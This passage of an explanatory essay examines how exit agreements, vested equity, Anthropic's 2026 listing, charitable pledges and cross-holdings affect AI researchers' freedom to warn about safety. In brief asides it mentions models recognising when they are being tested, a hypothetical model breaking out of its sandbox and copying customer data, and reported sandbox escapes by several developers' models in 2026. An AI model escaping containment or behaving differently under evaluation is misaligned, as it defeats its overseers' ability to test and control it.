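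Kokotajlo wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in the future, but wasn't yet sure what he would say or whether the sacrifice was worth it. Another user asked whether he might have done more good by keeping the money and giving it away. Someone replied that signing a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably rule a person out of leadership in AI safety, so Kokotajlo's refusal had kept him eligible for work worth more than the money.

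He kept his equity, though he had expected to lose it when he decided not to sign. Piper first reported that he had given it up, which he believed at the time, but OpenAI's promise not to cancel vested units covered people who had not signed, and he later confirmed that he still had his. Since he left in April, his 60 days had not run out when OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have enforced the deadline against him if the terms had stayed secret.

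### Other promises that outlast the job

Although Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement, the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI still limited what he could say. Exit agreements often combine several such promises, each restricting something different.

Suppose a former researcher believes her old employer released a model before finishing the safety tests. If she tells a newspaper that the company is careless, she may break a non-disparagement promise even though she reveals nothing secret. If she publishes the unfinished test results, she breaks a confidentiality agreement, even if the results make the company look good. A non-compete term would restrict her from working for a rival, and a non-solicitation term would stop her from persuading her old team to come with her.

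California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has long refused to enforce nearly all employee non-competes. OpenAI's release still listed non-competition among the obligations an employee could breach, although none of its numbered clauses contained a non-compete. British courts can enforce a non-compete if it is reasonable, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain. A non-compete may discourage a researcher from falling out with her employer if she would then have to spend a year away from her field, even though it doesn't directly stop her from speaking.

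Non-solicitation terms can restrict speech in a less obvious way. Anyone who signed OpenAI's release promised not to interfere with the company's relationships with its employees, suppliers or investors. A former researcher who publicly urged her colleagues to resign might have broken that promise without saying anything derogatory.

Confidentiality is the hardest of these restrictions to remove, because companies have good reasons for it. An AI developer holds customers' data, trade secrets and details of its defences against hackers, and few critics think former staff should be free to publish them. But OpenAI's definition of confidential information also covered policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies", and employees needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of them. OpenAI's memo of May 2024 dropped the promise not to criticise but left confidentiality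 in place. Former employees can therefore say that the company is unsafe, but often cannot disclose the evidence others would need to check the claim.

Users in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about how harmful confidentiality agreements are. One had signed several with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and considered them normal. Another replied that people often can't tell what a broad agreement covers, so they say almost nothing about the company. Both thought secret non-disparagement agreements were worse, because people may take a former employee's silence as approval.

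### Anthropic's severance agreements and terms elsewhere

In mid-2024 it came out that Anthropic, too, had asked at least some departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and had sometimes required them to keep the promise itself secret. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, responded on LessWrong that July. He said that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity.

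An Anthropic employee who refused to sign an exit agreement gave up extra money the company was offering her to leave, whereas one at OpenAI risked pay she had already earned. In both cases, the public heard nothing from the people who had signed and did not know why.

McCandlish said that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June. Anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the promise against people who raised safety concerns. In October 2024 the company added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from its models. The policy still allowed non-disparagement clauses, but not ones that stopped people from raising safety concerns or revealing the clause. Former employees who criticised Anthropic's treatment of staff or its business methods might be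 less well protected.

In May 2024, OpenAI announced standard exit terms with no non-disparagement clause and no cancellation of vested equity, and it has used them since. Much less is public about exit terms at Google DeepMind and xAI.

Meta invoked the non-disparagement promise in the severance agreement of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, and in March 2025 an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting her memoir about the company. She testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Her memoir was not mainly about AI, but the case shows that a large developer will sometimes enforce these terms, and that a person who can testify to lawmakers may still be barred from making the same criticisms while promoting a book.

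### The "Right to Warn" letter

Twelve days after OpenAI released its former employees, current and former AI company staff published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo helped organise it. The former OpenAI employees William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Ziegler signed by name, as did one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. Several people still at OpenAI signed anonymously because, Kokotajlo said, they feared retaliation.

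The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

- They should not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by taking away vested equity or other financial benefits.
- They should let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- They should allow staff to discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
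- They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other ways of reporting have failed.

By then OpenAI had already agreed to most of the first commitment. The last is much more demanding, because it would let an employee break confidentiality in the public interest and decide for herself when the other channels had failed. A company could reasonably worry that she might misjudge this, or publish details that help its rivals or hackers. The signatories answered that, without this exception, broad confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the companies that may be ignoring them.

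OpenAI replied that staff already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who represented the group without charge, told the New York Times that traditional whistleblower protections generally covered reports of illegal activity. Many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal activity.

### What the law protects

Since then, California and the European Union have extended whistleblower protection to people who work on AI, and a bill in Congress would do so across the United States. The table lists these laws alongside the older US securities rules.

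| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities whistleblower rules | Anyone with information, including staff of private companies | Possible breaches of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff and contractors of listed companies | Suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules | Managers, federal agencies or Congress |
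| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53 | Managers, internal investigators, the state attorney general or federal authorities |
| EU whistleblower directive, with the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and some other EU law | Internal channels or authorities; the public in limited cases |
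| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related breaches of federal law, security flaws, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

The securities rules apply to private companies because they also sell shares to investors. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The agency pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that required staff to give up such awards.

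OpenAI's release may have had a similar problem. It let former staff give information to government agencies but made them waive any money recovered through claims that an agency brought on their behalf. Whether this waiver covered SEC awards is debatable, since the SEC does not sue on the whistleblower's behalf, but a former employee could easily have thought it did. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, partly because of this waiver.

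SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to what the letter asked for. Frontier developers in California may not use contracts to stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities, and may not retaliate against those who do. The risk does not have to come from anything illegal. The largest developers must also give staff a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking one can be a reportable violation.

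The law is narrow in other ways. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It covers employees whose jobs include dealing with such risks, so a safety evaluator probably qualifies, but an engineer who comes across the same evidence by chance may not. California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer only if she reasonably believes someone has broken the law.

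The European rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They also let a worker go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on her report or she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. An employer cannot remove these rights by contract. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has a broader rule on what a worker can report. Under a 1998 law, she can report a likely danger to someone's health or safety even if nobody is breaking the law, but she has to meet stricter conditions before she takes it to the press.

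Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover many more people than SB 53, including former employees, and would bar companies from making staff waive their rights or arbitrate their claims. The bill has not become law, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

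Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Suppose an Anthropic researcher believes the company has told investors that it runs a safety test it has stopped running. If the statement matters to investors, it may be securities fraud, and Anthropic cannot legally punish her for reporting it to her manager or the SEC. She can also sue for retaliation in court, even if she agreed to arbitration when she was hired. But if the company accurately tells investors that it has stopped the test, there is no fraud to report, even if stopping it is dangerous.

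Many warnings fall outside all the American laws. A researcher might think that her company is moving too fast, that competition is making it less careful, or that nobody knows how to control the systems it plans to build next year. She may be right, but none of this is necessarily illegal, and it may be too general to count as a specific danger under SB 53 or the federal bill. Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is one such warning.

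American law also gives little protection to people who take their warnings to the public. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not protect disclosures to the press. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists journalists or outside safety groups such as METR among the people to whom staff can report. A researcher's freedom to warn the public still depends largely on what she has signed and whether the company chooses to enforce it.

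## Vested shares, stock listings and charitable pledges

Once a researcher's equity has vested and no exit agreement puts it at risk, she can resign and criticise the company without losing her shares. But her wealth still depends on the company's value until she sells the shares or gives them away. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 shows how large this financial interest can be and how long it can last.

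### How much Anthropic's staff own

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options had an intrinsic value of $98.2 billion, including $50.1 billion for vested options, according to figures IBTimes UK took from the company's registration statement. Intrinsic value is the difference between the share price and the exercise price, added up over all the options. These figures use an estimated share price.

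RSUs are in addition to this. Anthropic expected to recognise its remaining $23.7 billion of RSU expense over an average of about 2.1 years, and it would have recorded $2.9 billion at once if it had completed the listing on 30 June. Neither figure changes with the share price, so both are poor estimates of what the units would sell for today.

Probably few Anthropic employees have vested option gains close to the average, which is about $9.4 million if June's total is divided among the roughly 5,300 people employed at the end of September. The company had only about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of the September staff had joined in the previous 21 months and had little time to vest. If the first 940 held 90% of the vested gains, they would average about $48 million each, and everyone else would average about $1.1 million. The real split isn't public. The total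 probably also includes options that belong to former employees, who aren't in the headcount, and it leaves out shares that people already own from exercising options earlier.

The lock-up allows another rough estimate of insiders' holdings. Financial Express reports that insiders other than the founders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day. If that was the 10% the lock-up allowed them to sell, the group's covered holdings come to about 3.2 billion shares, or $262 billion at the offer price of $83, before any cost of exercising options. But the group includes directors, officers and consultants as well as current and former employees. Working out a particular researcher's stake would require details of her grant, vesting dates and past sales.

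### Selling after the listing

Before the listing, a researcher who wanted to give up their financial interest in Anthropic would have struggled to do so. In May 2025 the company offered to buy shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years, but only up to 20% of each person's holding and no more than $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In a much bigger tender offer in April 2026, shareholders sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion, which was still small compared with the $50.1 billion of vested option gains two months later.

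The listing gave staff a public market, but the lock-up lets them sell their shares only in stages. Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering* gives the basic lock-up periods as 180 days for most holders and 365 days for the founders and some large investors. The exceptions matter more to employees than these basic periods. The table combines the stages that Financial Express, Mint and Gulf News describe, with dates counted from the pricing on 18 November.

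| When | Who | What they may sell |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Eligible current and former staff, and other non-founder insiders | 10% of their covered holdings |
| From 15 December 2026 | Investors with less than 0.5% of the company | A first portion |
| After the results for 2026, early in 2027 | Eligible staff and other non-founder insiders | A further 35% |
| After that | Most employees | The rest, through preset trading plans |
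| 17 May 2027 at the latest | Founders | Up to 29% |
| 18 November 2027 at the latest | Founders | The rest |

The invented researcher from earlier had 24,000 vested shares after two years. On the first day she could sell 2,400 of them, for about $233,000 at the closing price of $97.17, but she had to keep the other 21,600. The shares closed at $88.65 the next day, according to ANI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*, and had fallen below the offer price by Tuesday 24 November, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. By then, her locked-up shares had lost more than $306,000 in value in three trading days.

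The fall came as AI shares were dropping around the world and investors were worried about insiders selling. Only about 6% of the company traded freely at first, so even modest sales could move the price. Nothing suggests that a safety warning caused the fall. But it shows how a lock-up can leave someone exposed to the share price after she has decided she no longer wants the stake. If she had resigned on the first day to speak without a financial interest, she would still have owned nine-tenths of her shares the next morning.

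### Insider trading and unpublished incidents

American law forbids insiders from trading on material information that is not public. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. The law also covers shares in private companies, but it comes up far more often once employees can sell on an exchange.

Suppose a researcher learns that a model under test broke out of its sandbox, the isolated system meant to contain it, and copied customers' data. The company hasn't told anyone. If the news would matter to investors, she can't decide to sell her shares until it comes out, or tip off a friend who then sells. Resigning doesn't lift these restrictions, because she still knows what happened. If she publishes the story, the price may fall before she can sell, and she may breach her confidentiality agreement. She therefore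 can't sell her shares first and warn people afterwards.

A researcher's belief that advanced AI could kill everyone is not inside information if it rests on public arguments, however strongly she holds it. Anthropic's prospectus has about 80 pages of risk factors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that existential risk gets only a brief mention. Some cases are harder to judge, such as when a researcher's general fear has grown because of test results that only the company has seen.

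Preset 10b5-1 plans deal with part of this problem. An employee sets one up when she has no material nonpublic information, and the planned sales can go ahead even if she later learns some. Most listed companies require such plans only of top executives and some finance and legal staff, and let everyone else sell in the weeks after an earnings report, according to Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*. Anthropic chose to apply them much more widely. Staff will have about five days each quarter to set one up.

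Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser with clients at Anthropic, told Business Insider that the plans could let executives speak more freely to employees about sensitive matters. This could be good for safety if more researchers hear about incidents as a result. Without the plans, a company worried about what its staff might do with bad news could share it with only a small group.

The plans might also tempt a researcher whose next sale is due in May to hold back a warning until June. She could benefit from the delay without trading on a secret. But the plan might not protect her if she set it up with that in mind, because the rule requires her to act in good faith.

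### The founders' 80% pledges

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their personal equity in the company to philanthropy. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each had about 240 million shares before the listing, or roughly 1.4% of the company. Sataua (2026) calculated in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the pledges were worth about $79 billion at the price of the last private funding round. At the offer price, they were worth about $112 billion.

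Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, and does not specify when the founders will give or to whom. A founder who changed their mind would break a public promise but not a contract. It therefore makes sense to count all the shares as the founder's until the founder donates them.

The founders have so far given away or sold only a small part of their shares. By the end of September, Dario Amodei had moved about 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that a donor gives to irrevocably and then recommends grants from over time. He no longer owns those shares but still votes them. He and Daniela Amodei each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million. *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that existing holders sold 23,648,646 shares in total,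 exactly seven times that number, so the other five founders very likely sold the same number each.

Even if the founders keep their promises in full, they will still have a very large interest in the share price. A fifth of 240 million shares is 48 million, worth almost $4 billion at $83 each, and a $10 fall in the price would cost the owner $480 million. A founder can also give shares away without losing power. The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share with no economic rights. Each keeps a say in how to use those votes as long as he or she retains 2% of the ordinary shares owned at the listing, as Sataua explains.

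Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees the company describes as financially disinterested, can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so people with a great deal of Anthropic stock may still have the final say.

### What matching does to a pledge

Many employees have also made pledges. About half of them take part in a scheme in which Anthropic adds to the shares they give to charity, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that Anthropic adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer employees. Anthropic contributes Class N shares, which carry no vote but are otherwise much like ordinary shares.

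The company had set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff made before 30 September. TechCrunch, as summarised by UA.News, estimates that employees' gifts are worth about $23 billion and the company's match about $53 billion. If those estimates are right, the match averages about 2.3 to 1, and about two-thirds of the pledged shares must qualify for the higher rate.

With 3-to-1 matching, a charity receives four shares for every share an employee gives. If the price falls by $10 before the charity sells them, the charity loses $40 and the employee personally loses nothing, whereas she would have lost $10 if she had kept her share. The pledge can therefore give her more or less reason to protect the share price, depending on how much she cares about the charity.

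Suppose she values a dollar for the charity at *v* dollars for herself. If she keeps the share, she loses $1 when the price falls by $1. If she pledges it, the same fall is as bad for her as losing 4*v* dollars. The pledge therefore weakens her interest in the price only if *v* is less than a quarter. But leaving tax aside, someone who cared that little about the charity would rather keep the share. An employee who gives because she wants the charity to have the money therefore has, by her own values, at least as strong an interest in the share price as before. The same reasoning applies to a 1-to-1 match, where the threshold is a half.

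This somewhat overstates the case, because people don't weigh money so neatly. The prospect of paying off a mortgage may well distort someone's judgement more than a larger gift to a malaria charity would, even if she sincerely thinks the charity matters more. She may also have pledged for her reputation and care little about how much the gift ends up being worth.

The cause to which an employee has pledged her shares can also affect her willingness to give a warning that would lower their price. If she has pledged them to fight malaria, she may see the warning as taking money from sick children. If she has pledged them to AI safety, she has less reason to keep quiet for the sake of the gift, because she can hope that the warning itself will achieve some of what she wanted the money to achieve.

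An employee's financial interest ends only when someone sells the shares. A pledge to donate them changes nothing in law. Transferring them to a donor-advised fund ends her ownership, but the amount she can recommend in grants still depends on Anthropic's share price until the fund sells. Under the lock-up, many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

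Anthropic has also put 846,840,960 shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which may give to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by 50%. At $83 a share, the fund is worth about $70 billion. If the price rose 50% to $124.50 and the board added the first 2%, the fund would more than double to around $150 billion. Anyone who hopes for a grant from the fund therefore has good reason to want Anthropic to grow.

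The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, and the company has not yet explained how it will choose recipients. It has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. That restriction doesn't cover a grant to a research group whose reports influence lawmakers. A nonprofit that criticised Anthropic while applying to the fund would be criticising the company it was asking for money, whereas staff gifts come from thousands of separate people.

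### Charities that expect gifts from Anthropic's staff

Much of the staff money will probably go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. Charities have been preparing for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months identifying what would stop it from growing quickly, and has secured investment to build a supply chain for the mobile phones its recipients need. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes a donor, Kaufman, who reasons that if a lot of money is coming next year, his own donations do more good now.

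By Davis's definition, GiveDirectly has no conflict of interest, however much it may want these gifts, because nobody relies on it to judge AI companies. A nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities does have one, even if it has never owned shares.

Offended donors are a bigger financial risk to such a nonprofit than a lower share price. Suppose it expects 100,000 shares, a quarter from employees and the rest from the company's match. At $83 each, they are worth $8.3 million. If the nonprofit publishes a damning evaluation and the share price falls by 5%, it loses $415,000. But if the employees take offence and give to someone else, it loses the full $8.3 million, including the match. A 5% chance of that has the same expected cost as the 5% fall in price.

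Critics can object to the arrangement without supposing that anyone makes threats. Anthropic's employees will give to groups whose work they find sensible, and most of them presumably believe that a careful company can be right to build frontier AI. Groups that help such a company test its models would then tend to get more than groups that want it to stop. After some years, the groups that help would have more staff and influence, even if every donor gave in good faith. Charities may also change how they behave in the hope of a gift, before any money arrives. *incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns about charities that are less than honest to win over Anthropic staff.

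Safety nonprofits have relied largely on the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose organisation, Coefficient Giving, is the field's main funder. The next wave of money will come from shares in the companies that these nonprofits examine. The Next Web argues that if AI shares crash, the budget for scrutiny will shrink just when the need for it grows. A crash would plainly reduce funding for any group that depends on unsold shares. Whether the need for scrutiny would grow depends on the reason for the crash. The world would need more scrutiny after a serious accident, but it might need less if the models had merely turned out to be less useful than investors hoped.

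One reply is that the donors are too varied to act as a bloc. Roughly 2,600 people take part in the matching scheme. Only a little over 60 current and former employees have pledged a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, a group with roots in effective altruism, according to Financial Times figures cited by Dagens PS. Some donors are frightened of AI and may want to fund harsh criticism of their employer. This is a fair answer to fears of a coordinated plot, but it does less to address the worry about selection, since people who think Anthropic should not exist mostly don't work there.

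Defenders can also point to evaluators who have criticised companies despite such ties. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. An Anthropic researcher also sits on SaferAI's advisory board, yet SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times. The article still objects to the arrangement, arguing that drug research would require disclosure of such ties whatever the results. The downgrades are decent evidence that Tallinn's funding has not made SaferAI lenient towards Anthropic, though a group without such a funder might have been harsher.

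Funders can reduce some of the pressure. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has rejected the idea that his organisation is in effect an Anthropic foundation. A nonprofit that receives shares can sell them at once. It then has no direct interest in Anthropic's share price, and the donor can't take the gift back if she dislikes the next report. She can still decline to give again, so a nonprofit that depends on each year's gifts gains less independence from selling than one with several years of reserves.

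Funding from other sources would help more. Governments pay for some of this work, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, and so do foundations whose wealth has nothing to do with AI. If Anthropic's employees supplied a tenth of an evaluator's budget rather than most of it, the evaluator could publish a report they hated without risking its survival.

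## Stakes in more than one developer

People who move between AI companies often end up owning part of more than one. Bad news about one company can then lower the value of their stake in it while raising the value of their stake in another. It is therefore hard to tell which warnings would cost an AI shareholder money without knowing which companies they own shares in and how much of each.

### How people come to hold several developers

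Researchers usually acquire stakes in more than one developer by changing jobs, since they keep their vested shares in the old company and begin to earn shares in the new one. Niki Parmar, one of the inventors of the transformer, worked at Google, co-founded the start-ups Adept and Essential AI, and then joined Anthropic, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*. Someone with that career could own shares in four AI companies, though which shares Parmar has kept isn't public.

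Marriage can have the same effect, since couples normally share their gains. Others invested early, as Dustin Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Jaan Tallinn did in Anthropic. Sam Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He also testified that he had given OpenAI's early employees equity interests he owned, worth a multiple of the $3.75 million he had donated to the company.

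A fund can hold shares in several developers on behalf of investors who did not choose between them. For example, Destiny100 bought shares of OpenAI and Anthropic from existing holders, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Some researchers get a stake in a rival through their own employer's shares. Google owns roughly 14% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $135 billion at Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in June, based on figures in Fortune (2026). If we assume that Alphabet, Google's parent, was worth $4 trillion at the time, a Google DeepMind researcher with $2 million in Alphabet shares would have had an indirect stake of about $68,000 in Anthropic. Amazon, which also trains its own models, owns a percentage of Anthropic in the mid-to-high teens, according to Fortune. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls such investments hedges on the companies' own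 AI work.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. He started at OpenAI, where he was a core contributor to GPT-4o and co-wrote research on the inner workings of neural networks. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for putting safety first, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. A week before he resigned, he switched from training models to safety research, but the change didn't relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom".

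He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, and the post had more than 115 million views by the next day. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) quotes his comparison of the two. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible as they were. CTV News reported that he considered Anthropic's efforts genuine but thought no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

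Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his vesting cliff, but he has said the financial cost barely affected his decision.

He told Mills he no longer had anything to gain from inflating Anthropic's valuation. That was true, but he still had his OpenAI equity, whose value probably depends on many of the same hopes about AI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he hasn't disclosed how much he holds or what it is worth. The title is part of his answer to a Stanford professor who asked why he had kept the equity. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, so his holding could be worth millions. But his own grants may have been larger or smaller than average, and he may have sold some shares.

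Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing, and said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He had seen what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He had also seen models recognise when they were being tested, which he described as a daily fact of working with them. As further evidence of danger, he cited recent break-ins by AI models, which were already public. As Gizmodo noted, he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

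Coxon's warning was mainly a forecast by someone who had worked on the technology. Others agreed with much of it, though their financial positions probably differed from his. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that employees are more concerned the more senior they are. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. All three very likely had equity in their employers. Coxon's particular mix of holdings can't explain a view that people with other holdings share.

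He doesn't doubt the danger, but at the Stanford event he said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have done more good by staying and working on safety. He also said he might go back. If he did, he would presumably receive a new grant and could then have stakes in two developers.

### Adding up the stakes

To work out what a piece of news does to a holder's wealth, multiply each stake by the change in that company's share price and add up the results:

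*change in wealth = (stake in A × change in A's price) + (stake in B × change in B's price) + …*

Suppose a man has $2 million in company A and nothing in its rival, company B. He publishes a warning about B's safety. Some of B's customers move to A, so A's shares rise by 1% and B's fall by 3%. He gains $20,000. If he had warned about the whole industry instead, and both companies' shares had fallen by 3%, he would have lost $60,000.

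If he also holds $1 million in B, the warning about B still earns him $20,000 on his shares in A but costs him $30,000 on his shares in B, a net loss of $10,000, so he can no longer profit from attacking B. The industry-wide warning costs him $90,000, which is 50% more than it would without the second stake.

He would break even on the warning about B if his stake in B were a third of his stake in A, or about $667,000, because B's fall is three times as large as A's rise. With a smaller stake in B, he still gains from criticising B.

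The hardest number to estimate is how much the warning changes the share price of the company it doesn't name. In the example, A's shares rise because customers switch to A. But investors might conclude that A has the same problem, or that governments will now regulate both companies. A's shares would then fall too, and the man would lose money on a warning about a company he owns no shares in. AI models from several developers broke out of their test environments in 2026, which gives investors some reason to treat one company's accident as evidence about the others.

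Like the man with shares only in A, Coxon had equity in only one developer, OpenAI. This gave him a financial reason to attack only Anthropic and present OpenAI as the safer company. Instead he criticised both, was harsher about OpenAI's staff, and called for a slowdown that would probably reduce OpenAI's value. If that value fell by 3%, he would lose $30,000 for each $1 million of his equity. His shares can't explain why he was gentler about Anthropic, but ordinary loyalty to his most recent colleagues could.

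### Whether one person's words can move the price

The calculation assumes that the warning changes share prices, but one person's warning rarely does. If the man with $2 million in A thinks his industry-wide warning has a 1% chance of causing a 3% fall, his expected loss is only $600, which is too little to keep most people quiet about human extinction.

Coxon's warning had no obvious effect on prices either, although few warnings have had a larger audience. Anthropic's last private valuation before he spoke was $965 billion, and it listed ten weeks after his post at about $1.5 trillion. Reports in early September had suggested it might list at up to $2 trillion, so one could argue that his post and the public alarm that followed lowered the company's valuation. But AI shares generally had fallen sharply by the time of the listing, and nobody can separate the two effects. OpenAI was still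 private and had no daily share price. Investors also have little reason to change their estimates after a warning that contains no new facts.

He may have had more influence through politics. Altman and Dario Amodei both endorsed pacing after he resigned, and a government could move prices far more than any post by forcing every developer to slow down. Still, a researcher deciding whether to speak can't count on their post spreading.

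Shares may affect an ordinary holder's judgement more through sympathy and belief than through expected profit. Someone who owns part of a company may follow its news more closely than its rivals', enjoy its successes and want to think that joining it was a good decision. Even if she does not expect her opinion to change the share price, this attachment could lead her to take the company's safety promises more seriously than they deserve.

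The two explanations lead to different predictions. If people are protecting their expected profit, someone with a large stake and a large audience should be much more biased than someone with a small stake and no audience, and the bias should disappear once a person sells. If the bias comes from sympathy, a small holding could matter nearly as much as a large one, and the bias could survive a sale. Sympathies also don't add up across holdings the way money does. A researcher who left her old employer after a bitter quarrel may be glad to see it fail, even if she still owns far more of it than of her new one.

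### What *Musk v. OpenAI* revealed

Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit went to trial in the spring of 2026, and several witnesses had to describe their holdings under oath. The largest known stake kept by someone who left for a rival belongs to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who founded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build very advanced AI safely. He testified that his OpenAI equity was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*.

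Ilya Sutskever's $7 billion stake in OpenAI is about 0.8% of the company at the $852 billion valuation in Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, his own company, at $32 billion in April 2025. Unless he owned more than about 22% of it, his OpenAI stake was worth more than his share of Safe Superintelligence. He might therefore have lost money if Safe Superintelligence beat OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the two valuations are a year apart and his share of Safe Superintelligence isn't public. The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation* also notes that the court filings don't give the legal form or vesting schedule of his OpenAI stake.

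The objection that one person's words don't move prices is much weaker for Sutskever. A 1% change in OpenAI's value was worth $70 million to him, and he was testifying in a case in which Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and the removal of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Next Web observes that the stake complicated his position as a witness for this reason. Although the stake gave him a reason to protect OpenAI, he told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of Altman's dishonesty. That counts against the simple theory that people say whatever raises the value of their shares. But a witness under oath has less choice about what to say than someone writing a blog post, and Sutskever may have believed that OpenAI would do better under someone else.

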